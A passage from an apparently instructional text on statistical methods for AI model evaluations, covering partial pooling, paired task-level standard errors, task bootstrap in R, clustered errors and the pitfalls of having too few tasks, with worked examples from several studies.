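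Unlike fixed effects, random intercepts assume that a task's difficulty is unrelated to which models attempted it. If older models attempted only the older and easier problems, as may have happened on LiveCodeBench, a random-intercept regression counts part of that easiness as ability in the older models. The error is small with many runs per task and disappears when every model attempts every task.

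### Partial pooling

Random effects also improve the estimates for single tasks. Fixed effects estimate each task from its own runs alone. *Partial pooling* instead moves each estimate towards the average, and moves noisy estimates furthest. For the lead on one task, the result is approximately

w × (lead on this task) + (1 − w) × (average lead), where w = t²/(t² + 2v/n).

With t at 20 points, v at 0.11 and five runs per cell, the weight w on a task's own result is 0.48. If Model B leads by 60 points on one task and by 10 on average, the pooled estimate of its lead on that task is 34 points. With 50 runs per cell, w rises to 0.90 and the estimate rises to 55 points.

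The same formula helps when an evaluator tests many prompts and picks the one with the highest score. Suppose the true gains from a set of prompts average 2 points with a standard deviation of 3, and each measured gain has a standard error of 7. A prompt with a measured gain of 12 points then has a pooled estimate of 3.6. Pooling reduces the exaggeration that comes from picking the highest score, whereas a correction for multiple comparisons changes the significance threshold.

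In practice the spread has to be estimated from the data. When Belotti and colleagues promised money to 23 language models, the estimated effects had a standard deviation of 3.3 points, slightly less than run noise alone should produce. The best estimate of the true spread is therefore zero, and partial pooling replaces all 23 estimates with the average gain of 0.5 points. This is too much pooling, because the true spread could easily be 1 or 2 points. Bayesian regressions, such as those in the HiBayES project, account for this uncertainty by averaging over plausible values of the spread.

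Pooling also treats an exceptional result on a task as probably due to luck. An evaluator who suspects that a task really is different, perhaps because its answer was in a model's training data, should look at that task's unpooled result.

### One difference per task

There is a much simpler way to account for task noise. The analyst calculates Model B's lead on each task, takes the standard deviation s of those leads, and divides it by √T. Nothing has to separate t from v, because s² already estimates t² + 2v/n. This is the paired standard error that Miller recommends, and Lamberti's analysis of 36 task-level differences also starts from one difference per task. In R, with one row per cell:

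```
rate <- with(d, tapply(successes / (successes + failures),
                       list(task, model), mean))
lead <- rate[, "B"] - rate[, "A"]
t.test(lead)

set.seed(1)
boot <- replicate(10000, mean(sample(lead, replace = TRUE)))
quantile(boot, c(0.025, 0.975))
```

The last three lines are a *task bootstrap*. The computer draws T tasks at random from the T tested, allowing repeats, and calculates the average lead. It does this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the averages form the interval. It includes all the runs for each task it draws, because resampling single runs would treat five runs on one task as if they were runs on five different tasks.

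Clustered standard errors, which appeared earlier for batches of runs, serve the same purpose in a regression. The ordinary formula squares each observation's deviation and adds up the squares, while the clustered formula adds up the deviations within each cluster before squaring, so deviations in the same direction reinforce one another. When each task is a cluster, a model's consistent strength on one task counts as noise, which is right for a claim about other tasks.

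Tasks sometimes come in groups. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and MGSM has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages. When Miller analysed results from Anthropic's models, treating each passage or problem as a cluster made the standard error 3.05 times as large on DROP and 1.88 times as large on MGSM. With the increase seen on DROP, its questions carry about as much information as 1,000 independent ones.

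### Fifteen tasks in mobility data engineering

García-Carrasco and colleagues used both methods. They gave 16 small models 15 tasks, such as cleaning a public-transport timetable or linking museums to the nearest stop. Each model attempted each task five times in each of three conditions, for 3,600 runs. They calculated intervals with a task bootstrap, and note that intervals calculated over single attempts are typically about 1.5 times narrower. For example, a model with 9 billion parameters succeeded in 60 of 75 attempts when it could open files and run code. The bootstrap interval for its 80% success rate runs from 63% to 93%, while Wilson's method, which treats the 75 attempts as independent, gives 70% to 87%.

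The main finding still clearly holds with the wider intervals. In a linear regression with task fixed effects and standard errors clustered by task, access to files and code raised the success rate by 32 points over a single attempt without that access, with an interval of 20 to 43.

García-Carrasco and colleagues say their intervals apply to this set of tasks, not to data engineering in general. They are right to be careful, because all 15 tasks came from one project that the researchers took part in. But the intervals come from a task bootstrap, which imitates drawing new tasks from the same source. For conclusions about these 15 tasks alone, only the variation between runs matters, so the intervals are wider than they need to be.

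The best model's bootstrap interval is probably too narrow to support claims about tasks beyond the 15 tested. The model solved 14 tasks on all five attempts and the other on four, and its interval is 96% to 100%. The bootstrap resamples only these tasks, so it can't account for tasks the model always fails. If the model always failed one in ten similar tasks, a random set of 15 would still include none of those 21% of the time.

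### When there are too few tasks

In the worked example, the leads of 10, 20 and 10 points have a standard deviation of 5.8 points. Dividing by √3 gives a standard error of 3.3 points, and 13.3/3.3 gives a t statistic of 4.0 (unrelated to the spread t). A value of 4.0 would be very strong evidence from a hundred tasks, but three tasks give only 2 degrees of freedom, so significance at the 5% level requires 4.30. The p-value is 0.057.

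The standard error of 3.3 points is also too small. Run noise alone gives the average lead a standard error of 10.4 points, and task noise can't reduce it. With ten runs per cell, run noise should give the measured leads a standard deviation of about 18 points, even if the true lead were the same on every task. Three leads would agree this closely by chance about one time in ten.

Three tasks are too few to estimate the spread of leads across tasks well, and a 95% interval for its standard deviation runs from 3 to 36 points. Subtracting the run variance, following the formula for s², gives a negative estimate of t², which software reports as zero. Wang shows that skipping this subtraction can also mislead in large evaluations. With five runs on each MATH500 question and 2,000 resampled questions, the uncorrected estimate of task variance was still typically off by about 70%.

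A mixed model has the same difficulty, and the software gives a "singular fit" warning when the model estimates a spread as exactly zero or a correlation as perfect. *Asymmetrical cross–linguistic semantic activation in Portuguese–English–Chinese trilinguals*, a word-recognition study, had this problem even with 24 items per translation direction and left out the random slopes. That made the regression stable, but its standard errors don't account for variation in the effect between items.

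The bootstrap does not reveal the problem, because all three leads are positive. Every resampled average is therefore positive too, and the 95% interval is 10 to 20 points. The problem is much milder with 15 tasks, where a simple bootstrap interval is about 12% narrower than the t-test's, which uses a multiplier of 2.14 instead of 1.96.

An evaluator with only a few tasks can still make a sound claim about those tasks by fitting the fixed-effects regression and reporting the result for each task. To support a claim about other tasks, the evaluator should use the next run to test a new task.
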